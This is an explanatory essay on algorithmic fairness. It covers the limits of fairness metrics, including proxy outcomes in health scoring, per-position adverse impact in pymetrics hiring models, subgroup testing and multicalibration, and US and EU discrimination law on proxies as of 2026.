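### Changing the decision instead of the metric

Ben Green argued in 2022 that this debate is too narrow. The differences in base rates behind the conflict often come from past injustice. Adjusting a bail algorithm leaves that injustice in place and assumes that high risk is a reason to detain someone. Green would start with the inequality, ask which reforms would reduce it, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help.

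For example, a court could respond to a defendant's high risk of missing a hearing by offering a reminder and a lift instead of detention. Error rates would still be unequal, but a false positive would now mean an unnecessary lift. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson similarly proposes treating high risk as a sign that someone needs support. Hedden, who disagrees with Green about the metrics, also thinks the best remedy for an unjust result may lie outside the algorithm, for instance in changes to taxes or criminal justice.

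This is the most attractive answer where an institution is free to choose it. But a judge who has to rule on a defendant today can't wait for social reform. Help can also be scarce, and then a false negative means that someone who needs it goes without. People also disagree about which inequalities to correct and how. Elected governments have a process for settling that, but according to the survey, private companies probably lack the expertise or the incentive to do it well.

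### Enforcing a criterion in practice

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a widely used tool that sets a different threshold for each group after training. The study ran eight evaluations on data from areas such as criminal justice, lending, health and education. Using the tool to equalise selection rates narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 percentage points, but made things worse in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5 points. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and two of the three failures came from the same set of farm loans.

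Much of the apparent failure at the high end came from how the gap was measured. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the measure compared the highest and lowest group rates, however small the groups. With groups of fewer than 30 people excluded from the measure, the tool narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining case improved when Narla chose the thresholds using data the model had not seen in training.

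The loss of accuracy varied widely. On one set of law school records, three models cut the gap by 96% to 97%, but one lost 16 percentage points of accuracy and another only 1.

A system can satisfy a fairness criterion without helping anyone. In a consumer lending dataset, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The tool reduced the ratio to 0.97 by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from less than 4%. Only 20% actually defaulted. A lender that refused everyone predicted to default would turn away at least ten times as many of the poorest borrowers as before. Part of the increase in predicted defaults came from another setting in the tool, which Narla did not test separately. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) relates this kind of risk to the saying that a measure stops being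 a good measure once it becomes a target.

A correction that works on past records can also fail on new cases, as happened in Amsterdam. The city built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the project in 2025. The model did not use nationality or sex, but early tests showed that it wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The city changed how much weight each past case had in training, and the difference largely disappeared in tests.

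In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The city then abandoned the model.

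## What can a system that passes a fairness test still get wrong?

Fairness metrics use the data an organisation has recorded, usually one outcome and a few broad groups, and they average over many decisions. They can miss unfair treatment if the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters, if the problem occurs only in some jobs or places, or if it affects a group that nobody thought to compare. More tests help, but no finite list of tests can rule out every difference between groups.

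### Predicting cost instead of illness

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex health problems extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the US each year.

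The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and linked the scores to the patients' later bills, diagnoses and test results. The hospital automatically put forward for the programme everyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's cost of care for the next year from one year's insurance claims.

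The software used cost as a substitute for the need for care, and it predicted cost fairly. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Comparing selection rates would not have shown a disadvantage for Black patients either. They made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile of scores, so the software selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients.

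Yet at the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Their high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia were also more severe. Black patients were selected at a higher rate, but that rate was still too low given how much greater their needs were.

The scores understated those needs because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference averaged $1,801 a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, such as difficulty getting to a clinic, doctors' attitudes and patients' distrust of the health system. They cited a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was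 also Black.

A simple example shows why calibration did not help. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition of a White patient and $1,500 on each one of a Black patient. Software that predicts cost perfectly will give a score of $6,000 to a White patient with three conditions and to a Black patient with four. If spending per condition in group g is k_g, then

number of conditions at score s = s / k_g.

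At every score, Black patients have 2,000 / 1,500 = 1.33 times as many conditions. More accurate cost predictions would not close this gap, because it exists even when the predictions are perfect.

### Choosing a different outcome

Obermeyer and colleagues give two easily confused estimates of what a fairer tool would do. The better-known one comes from a simulation that replaced White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the swaps relied on how ill the patients turned out to be, information that no software has in advance.

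The other estimate comes from models that a hospital could use. The researchers trained three models in the same way on the same inputs, changing only the outcome each one predicted.

| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
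| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way also accounted for less of the spending, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money. Predicting cost was therefore a reasonable choice for the manufacturer, and the rest of the industry had made it too.

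The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried an outcome that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors made the final decision about who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

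A hospital can check for this kind of problem without a large study. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on the same case. Using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the data, AEquity identified which of the three outcomes in the table would produce the least bias. However, it can choose only among recorded outcomes.

### Arrests and other records

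The same problem is harder to fix in criminal justice. Suppose that 30% of the people with a certain risk score are arrested again, in both of two groups. If the police catch a share c_g of the reoffenders in group g, and never arrest an innocent person, then

P(reoffends | score) = P(arrested | score) / c_g.

If the police catch 60% of reoffenders in a heavily patrolled group and 40% in another, a score that corresponds to a 30% chance of arrest in both groups means a 50% chance of reoffending in the first and 75% in the second. The score is calibrated for arrest but overstates the first group's risk relative to the second's. Comparing error rates would not reveal this, because they are also calculated from arrests.

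Medical researchers could use diagnoses and blood tests, but there is no record of undetected crimes. A court can avoid part of the problem by predicting something it observes directly, such as whether a defendant misses a hearing. Employers have a similar problem when their hiring software predicts supervisors' ratings, because supervisors may be biased.

Even a perfectly accurate record can reflect discrimination, as Kusner and Loftus point out in a 2020 comment reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Employers who discriminate against disabled people make it harder for them to repay loans. A lender can approve the same share of disabled and non-disabled people who repay, and so meet one of the two conditions of separation. But that measure leaves out the disabled people who would have repaid if employers had treated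 them fairly.

### Averages that hide particular jobs

The study of pymetrics, the vendor that screens applicants with online games, shows how much an overall figure can hide. Across all 4.2 million applications, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The company aims to remove bias from every model it builds, and researchers it funded confirmed that seven of its models were trained with a constraint against adverse impact.

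Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary of their own study, explains how an average across jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. A tool might often recommend Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose it recommends 60% of White applicants for each job, but 75% of Black applicants for the warehouse job and 45% for the finance job. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs, both groups have an overall rate of 60%, but the impact ratio in finance is only 0.75 (45% divided by 60%).

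Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data for Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) had an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. Some results will look significant by chance in hundreds of tests, so the team applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5% of the flagged positions. This left 82 positions (10.6%), of which about four might be false alarms. For Asian applicants, the corrected figure was 47 of 883 positions (5.3%).

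The problem was also easy to miss at levels between a single job and the whole company. When the researchers compared groups within each position and averaged the results, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.84. Averages for whole occupations were also above 0.8, except in architecture and engineering, where few positions had enough data. After the correction, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales positions.

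The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all applications submitted by Black applicants. Stanford HAI and the Stanford article *AI hiring tools show racial bias* both wrongly give 26% as the share of Black *applicants* who applied to these positions. That share was 30.7%, which is higher because some people applied for several jobs. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

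The researchers did not guess the race of the roughly 60% of applicants who had none on record. They expect they undercounted the affected applications, partly because they couldn't test positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. The 10.6% figure could be too high or too low for the positions as a whole, since people who report their race may differ from those who don't.

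The study does not explain the disparities. Some ways of playing the games may be proxies for race, or the employees whom companies chose as examples may have been mostly White. The researchers could not check whether the rejected applicants would have done the job well, or whether pymetrics could have built equally useful models with less adverse impact. They also did not see whom the employers hired. The results cover one vendor's games between 2018 and 2022, so they may not apply to software that reads résumés.

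A fairness constraint that works in training can also fail on real applicants, as happened with Amsterdam's welfare model. Narla describes a similar risk for a lender whose mix of applicants changes after launch. The model's overall accuracy can stay steady while the gap between groups widens, so a lender that monitors only accuracy will not notice.

### Rejected by every employer

Comparing groups one employer at a time can also miss that the same people are rejected everywhere. Suppose ten employers each reject 40% of men and 40% of women. All ten satisfy independence, even if they all reject the same people.

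Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% received "do not recommend" for all four. If rejections had been independent, each with the average 41.8% probability, the figure would have been about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. This was far more than chance would predict, though it was only about 21 people.

pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone in many applications. In addition, positions at different companies shared 42 of the models. Someone who applied to two such companies got the same score from both, without a second chance.

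To see what would happen if people applied more widely, Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants. Each of the 939 people with usable results received recommendations from at least 52 models. But they would have had to apply to 25 positions, chosen from those that similar applicants had tried, to bring their risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%. If the models had made independent decisions, 10 applications would have been enough.

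The researchers attribute this pattern to employers' reliance on a single vendor. They compare it with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Applicants were rejected by every company about as often as they would be if the companies had decided independently. However, the experimenters made the invented applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who judge them separately will often reject the same people. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from sharing a vendor. The shared scores and models are more direct evidence that the vendor contributed to it.

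### Groups within groups

A system can treat men and women alike, and Black and White people alike, while disadvantaging Black women. In an earlier example, a firm hired 30% of Black women and White men but 70% of Black men and White women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. The problem can arise by accident. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), experiments in 2019 found that common methods for reducing bias often satisfied a fairness criterion for each broad group but violated it substantially for combinations of groups.

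In the pymetrics data, the amount of adverse impact found depends on how applicants are grouped. Only 17 positions had an adverse impact on women as a whole, but when Bommasani and colleagues divided applicants by both race and sex, 56 had an adverse impact on Black women. Those 56 positions received 43.8% of Black women's applications. The equivalent share was 35.4% for Black men, compared with 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase comes from a stricter comparison, because the highest selection rate among eight small groups will usually be higher than the highest among four larger ones.

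Kearns and colleagues propose testing a large collection of subgroups. A system passes for selection rates if, for every group in the collection,

(group's share of the population) × (gap between its selection rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ,

where γ is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. Suppose γ is 0.01. At the firm in the example, women pass because their rate equals the overall rate of 50%. Black women make up a quarter of applicants and have a rate 20 points lower, which gives 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, so the firm fails.

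Multiplying the gap by the group's size makes the test practical but leaves small groups unprotected. With γ at 0.01, a system always passes for a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, even if it rejects every member. For a group that makes up 2%, it passes unless the gap is over 50 points.

Any fairness test is less reliable when groups are small. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 applicants spread evenly would leave about ten people in each. If five of the ten are selected, the true selection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Even if the system treated everyone alike, testing each combination separately at the usual 5% level would flag about 51 of them by chance.

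The auditor also can't demand fairness for every possible group, because any system that makes mistakes is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the audit to groups that a relatively simple rule over the protected attributes can describe. The amount of data needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes rather than the number of combinations.

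There may be too many groups to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated group is as hard as predicting the system's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If a program can predict those decisions clearly better than chance, the system must be treating some group differently. Ordinary machine-learning programs often predict them well, but under standard assumptions no fast method always succeeds. An audit that finds an unfairly treated group is therefore stronger evidence than one that finds nothing.

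The same search can help build a fairer model. One program repeatedly looks for the group the model treats worst, and another adjusts the model in response. Kearns and colleagues tried this on a US community crime dataset with 18 protected attributes. The model's false positive rates became approximately equal across a very large collection of groups, and its predictions were still useful.

### Calibrating scores for many groups

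*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, applies the same idea to scores. It requires a score of 0.30 to mean a 30% risk in every group on a long list, including groups that overlap. For a group g, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the error as

Σᵥ P(in g and S = v) × | v − P(Y = 1 | in g and S = v) |,

which adds up the gaps between each score v and the true rate, weighted by how many people each gap affects. The error of the whole system is that of its worst group.

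Suppose 5% of the population are women under 25 with a score of 0.30, and 40% of them have the outcome. They add 0.05 × (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.005 to the error for young women. A developer can remove this error by raising their scores to 0.40, but that may disturb the calibration of another group that includes some of them, such as Black people. Calibrating each group separately can therefore fail when groups overlap.

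Repeating such corrections works, because each one makes the score more accurate. This one lowers the mean squared error by 0.05 × 0.10² = 0.0005. That error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below zero, so the developer needs at most 2,000 corrections of this size.

Multicalibration requires more data than ordinary calibration. To halve the error, a developer needs about four times as much data for ordinary calibration. Multicalibration also needs about four times as much if the list of groups is short and fixed, but about eight times as much if the list grows as the target gets stricter. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves that measuring the error of an existing score can take more computation than building a new multicalibrated one, so an outside auditor may have a harder task than the developer.

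Testing for fairness across more groups also doesn't correct the choice of the wrong outcome to predict. Even if the hospital had calibrated its scores for every combination of race, sex and age, they would still have predicted cost instead of illness.

### Why no finite list of tests is enough

Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ in any way, a system that satisfies every fairness criterion on a finite list will still violate some other criterion. An organisation therefore can't, in general, settle whether its system is fair by passing more tests.

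An example with three types of applicant shows the idea. A lender classes credit histories as short (1), medium (2) or long (3).

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Group B | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Difference (A − B) | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

The lender checks whether the groups have the same average length of history by multiplying each length by the difference between the groups' shares at that length, then adding the results. The sum is 1 × (−0.25) + 2 × 0.50 + 3 × (−0.25) = 0, so the groups pass, although nobody in group B has a medium history.

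A second criterion that uses the differences themselves as weights will always detect a difference between the groups. Here, the weighted sum is (−0.25)² + 0.50² + (−0.25)² = 0.375. A sum of squares is zero only if every difference is zero, so the system fails this criterion whenever the groups differ. The proof uses the same method for any list of criteria. The difference between the groups is a vector δ, and each criterion is a vector v that the system satisfies if v · δ = 0. However many criteria the system satisfies, it fails the criterion v = δ if the groups differ, because δ · δ is then greater than zero.

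If applicants have short, medium or long histories, two checks are enough to prove that the groups have the same mix, because if the shares of short and medium histories match, so does the share of long ones. But inputs such as income can take infinitely many values, so groups can match on any finite list of criteria and still differ. Likewise, nine comparisons can establish that a score from 1 to 10, such as COMPAS, is independent of group, but no finite number can do so for a score that takes every value between 0 and 1.

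This theorem applies even if base rates are equal and all the criteria are compatible, unlike the earlier impossibility results, which showed that certain criteria conflict when base rates differ.

The remaining difference may also be small. Smola and Smola calculated how much would remain after a system satisfied the best possible criteria, which check the ways the data vary most. In the COMPAS data, satisfying two of these criteria left a difference too small to measure. But the criteria are mathematical combinations of the inputs and may have little to do with familiar tests such as equal error rates.

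The theorem probably counts some differences that are not unfair. Smola and Smola use "unfairness" for any difference between the groups' data, whatever its cause and whether or not the system uses it. By that standard, a bank that lent to every applicant would still violate some criterion if men and women had different incomes. The genetic test for sickle cell anaemia discussed earlier would also violate some criterion. Few people would call either unfair. The theorem also does not cover individual fairness or causal definitions of fairness.

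The theorem proves that passing a list of tests does not show that two groups are alike, but identifying which of the remaining differences matter takes knowledge of the setting. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem in the hospital's software because they knew the programme was meant for sick patients, and so compared levels of illness among patients with equal scores. Smola and Smola likewise recommend choosing criteria to suit the people a system affects. They suggest, for example, that hiring may call for equal selection rates and criminal justice for equal error rates.

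## When does the law treat the use of a proxy as discrimination?

Discrimination law offers two main ways to challenge a proxy, and neither fits machine learning well. Direct discrimination concerns the reason for a decision. Banks that refused to serve whole neighbourhoods because of their residents' race, a practice called *redlining*, were using a proxy on purpose. But when a program learns from past loans that postcode predicts default, there may be no such purpose. Indirect discrimination concerns results, whatever the motive, but the law lets an organisation defend a rule that serves a real business need. A model relies on an input because it predicts something the organisation cares about, so the organisation can often use that defence.

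US courts also have no settled definition of a proxy for race. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, they have applied the label to location and ancestry, but not to pending criminal charges or to certain hairstyles strongly associated with one race. The article separates two concerns behind these cases. One is that an input may be equivalent to race in practice, so that using it amounts to intentional discrimination. The other is that it may correlate with race strongly enough to produce unequal results.

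### The three steps of a US claim

Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court extended it to unintentional harm. The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disadvantaged Black workers. Congress wrote this disparate-impact liability into the statute in 1991. A Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), describes the three steps of such a claim at trial.

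Suppose a delivery company trains a model to predict which applicants will stay for a year. One input is the distance from each applicant's home to the depot. The company has 500 White and 500 Black applicants, and the Black applicants tend to live further away. The table compares the company's model with two alternatives.

| Model | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio | Selected applicants who would stay a year |
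|---|---|---|---|---|
| With distance | 60% | 42% | 0.70 | 75% |
| Without distance | 58% | 54% | 0.93 | 70% |
| With a question about transport instead | 59% | 53% | 0.90 | 75% |

1. The applicants must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. Here the gap is too large to be luck, and it mostly disappears when the company removes distance. Unequal numbers alone are not enough. In 1989 the Supreme Court rejected a claim against an Alaskan salmon cannery that rested only on the different racial make-up of two kinds of job. If the parts of a selection process can't be separated for analysis, the 1991 Act lets applicants challenge the whole process, which could help when a model's inputs interact.
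2. The company must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. It can point out that without distance, fewer of the people it selects would stay.
3. The applicants can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the company refuses to adopt. The question about transport would qualify, since it keeps the 75% figure and raises the impact ratio to 0.90.

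None of these steps requires an explanation of why distance predicts who will stay. The company could pass the second step even if distance were predictive only because it reveals race. The third step, the search for a *less discriminatory alternative*, is therefore especially important in cases about proxies. It is also difficult for applicants, who would need to build or test other models to produce a table like this one.

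### When a proxy amounts to direct discrimination in EU law

In the US, disparate treatment requires intent or an explicit classification by the protected attribute. EU law on direct discrimination requires neither intent nor blame. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, by Hilde Weerts and colleagues, argues that using some proxies therefore counts as direct discrimination. Firms can rarely justify direct discrimination, but a ride-hailing company accused of indirect discrimination might argue that facial recognition is the only feasible way to keep passengers safe, even if it makes more mistakes with some groups.

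The argument starts from *Dekker*, a case in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a decision based on pregnancy as sex discrimination, because pregnancy is "inextricably linked" to sex. Weerts and colleagues turn this into two tests for a model:

- *Proxy capacity*: the model contains a criterion, or several criteria together, inextricably linked to a protected attribute.
- *Proxy use*: the model applies that criterion, and as a result treats someone less favourably.

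Suppose a hiring model gives a woman who has taken maternity leave a score of 0.62, below the threshold of 0.65. If the employer deletes the leave from her data and changes nothing else, she scores 0.71. The leave meets the first test because it can reveal her sex, and the second because the model's use of it lowered her score. If deleting it had not changed her score, it would meet only the first test.

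The link between a proxy and a protected characteristic need not work in both directions. Pregnancy reveals a person's sex, but sex is a poor guide to whether someone is pregnant. A definition that requires each to predict the other, like the one illustrated earlier with gym lockers, would therefore exclude pregnancy, the law's clearest example. Using a postcode where 80% of residents belong to one group probably isn't direct discrimination. A claimant would have to argue that it is indirect discrimination, which the bank could then try to justify.

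Many cases fall between these two. The Court of Justice has decided them by intuition, and not always consistently. Links that arise only when a model combines several inputs are a particular problem, because developers may not know about them. For example, it would be odd to call the link between being a single car-loan applicant and being a man in the German credit data inextricable, since it may be an accident of that dataset.

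What counts as use is also disputed. Weerts and colleagues imagine a model for selecting software engineers that gives a lot of weight to years of programming experience and almost none to degree subject. Changing only the degree subject on an application barely alters the score. But studying computer science also gives people more programming experience, so a test that includes this indirect effect would show that degree subject matters a great deal.

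Weerts and colleagues offer their tests to help identify the strongest claims of direct discrimination and to warn developers. A model that passes may still discriminate directly. For instance, EU law also covers decisions in which a protected attribute influenced someone's thinking, even subconsciously. Courts have no test for this influence that can easily be applied to a machine.

### Limits on proxy power

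US law could instead limit how much a model relies on proxies, regardless of intent. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, the legal scholar Frank Fagan considers three rules. The strictest bans proxies altogether. Another requires the model with the least total proxy power among those that achieve the same goal equally well. The third sets a maximum level of proxy power.

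Fagan illustrates the comparison with a bank that predicts default from two inputs, a change of surname and the number of joint accounts. When a statistician adds marital status, both inputs lose all their predictive power, so they were only standing in for it. The statistician then finds that military service predicts default just as well and has no connection with marital status. The bank should switch whatever its motives, because it loses nothing by doing so. Similarly, an army that can destroy a munitions factory with fewer civilian deaths should do so whether or not it intends those deaths.

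Real alternatives are seldom this convenient. Fagan mostly takes no position on how much accuracy a firm should give up to reduce discrimination, but suggests that a cap on the loss could settle cases where it is small, since small differences probably reflect how accuracy was measured. Fagan would have plaintiffs search for alternatives, provided they get data for testing, because defendants have little reason to look hard.

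*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* is more sceptical of technical solutions. In the 1920s, the US courts had to decide whether Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, was a "white person" who could become a citizen. The question sent to the Supreme Court mentioned his caste, ancestry and birthplace. If officials used such features to assign people to races, a statistician can't cleanly separate race from its proxies. On this view, deciding what counts as a proxy is a political choice that the law has left to programmers.

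The historical argument is a good reason to distrust any method claimed to remove race completely. It is a weaker objection to a cap, which only requires race to be a recorded category that people use to disadvantage others, not a natural fact. But someone would have to choose the cap, and a legislature could avoid part of the problem by choosing it openly.

### When correcting for race is itself unlawful

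A firm that finds a disparity may want to set a separate threshold for each group, as Lipton and colleagues proposed. US employers generally cannot do this, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Discarding a test because its results differ by race can also be unlawful. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out a promotion exam after White firefighters did better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was intentional discrimination because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Comparing several models before using any of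 them is therefore legally safer than changing people's results afterwards.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. Employers would then take a risk by choosing a model for its smaller impact on one race, which is what they are supposed to do under the third step of a disparate-impact claim.

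Universities face a similar restriction after *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against race-based admissions. Fagan explains that they can still recruit on the basis of income or languages spoken, which both correlate with race, but they can't use such inputs to disguise choosing by race.

On 29 June 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which had given employers some legal protection for voluntary programmes. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

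### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel advises the US government on what the law means. On 9 June 2026 it told the EEOC that the agency's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. That approach included the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under these guidelines, an employer whose test has an adverse impact usually has to produce a *validation study*, evidence that the test measures or predicts what the job requires.

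Almost every way of hiring affects some group more than another, so the Office of Legal Counsel argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers to watch racial results and make decisions based on race. The Constitution bars the government from compelling that. The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, and would limit it in three ways:

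- An employer needs to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and high-school graduation requirements are presumed to be related to the job.
- Applicants must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and must allege facts that make this plausible from the start.
- Any alternative must be just as effective, taking cost and other burdens into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

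In the example above, the delivery company would then probably win. Commuting distance is plausibly connected with staying in a job, and the company could argue that checking applicants' answers about transport would cost more. The same approach would protect most predictive models, because a developer can nearly always show that the inputs predict something useful.

The case for the opinion rests partly on a real burden on employers, who by the opinion's count must document 34 "essential" items for one common type of validation study. The opinion also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court limited a section of the Voting Rights Act to cases that suggest intentional discrimination. The Court had warned in 2015 that disparate-impact liability without safeguards could lead to racial quotas.

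The opinion fits less well with Title VII's history. It presumes that a high-school requirement is job-related, but the Supreme Court struck down that kind of requirement in *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court accepted that intent had not been shown and still ruled against the company. A presumption in the employer's favour is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, which puts the burden of proving business necessity on employers.

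The opinion does not bind the courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) says that employers can still be liable under Title VII, but predicts that they will use the opinion's arguments in future cases. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns employers not to treat the opinion as permission to stop monitoring hiring tests. After *Callais*, the Supreme Court might well accept some of the opinion's reasoning, but until it does, *Griggs* and the 1991 Act remain the law.

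### Whether the guidelines are still in force

The EEOC had apparently not finished withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines by early December 2026. By October it had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Its published plan, according to Ogletree, was to issue a final rule in November that would take effect in January 2027. A separate plan to end the record-keeping requirements was only at the proposal stage.

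The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC has also revoked its guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. These records are among the most common proxies for race in hiring.

Disparate impact would remain part of Title VII if the guidelines were withdrawn, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce it. Ogletree points out that employers would lose the accepted method of proving business necessity but would still be liable if they failed to prove it. Courts might continue to use the guidelines' standards.

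After a 2025 executive order, the Justice Department and the EEOC stopped using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, objected that AI hiring tools can contain "inherent biases", according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Without federal investigators, applicants have to find and prove such biases themselves.

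### Software vendors, Colorado and the EU AI Act

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in California, concerns whether applicants can sue the company that supplies hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, said that companies using Workday's platform had rejected him for more than 100 positions. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 the judge let him notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

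The age claim depends on a different statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left out of its opinion. Age is not a "suspect" category in US constitutional law, so the argument about race-based decisions doesn't apply in the same way.

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI covered decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. As passed, it required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, whether through unlawful treatment or impact. Those organisations would also have to assess the systems for this risk. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026.

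The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also imposes duties before anyone has proved discrimination. It classes many systems used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk, and requires their providers to examine training data for possible bias. Under strict conditions, providers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct that bias. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Both timetables could still change at the end of 2025, so a firm should check the current text of each law before relying on these dates.

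## What do trade secrets and opaque training hide from an auditor?

Most of the legal claims described above depend on evidence that belongs to somebody else. The applicants to the delivery company, for example, would need its records of past applicants and of who stayed.

A full test for proxies needs the items in this table, and it's rare for one organisation to hold them all.

| What the auditor needs | Who usually holds it | What stays unanswered without it |
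|---|---|---|
| Each person's inputs | Employer or vendor | Do any inputs, alone or together, reveal a protected attribute? |
| Definition of the outcome | Whoever trained the model | Does the model predict what matters, or a substitute outcome? |
| Training data | Vendor or model developer | Were the past records biased against a group? |
| The model | Vendor or model developer | Does the score depend on the proxy? |
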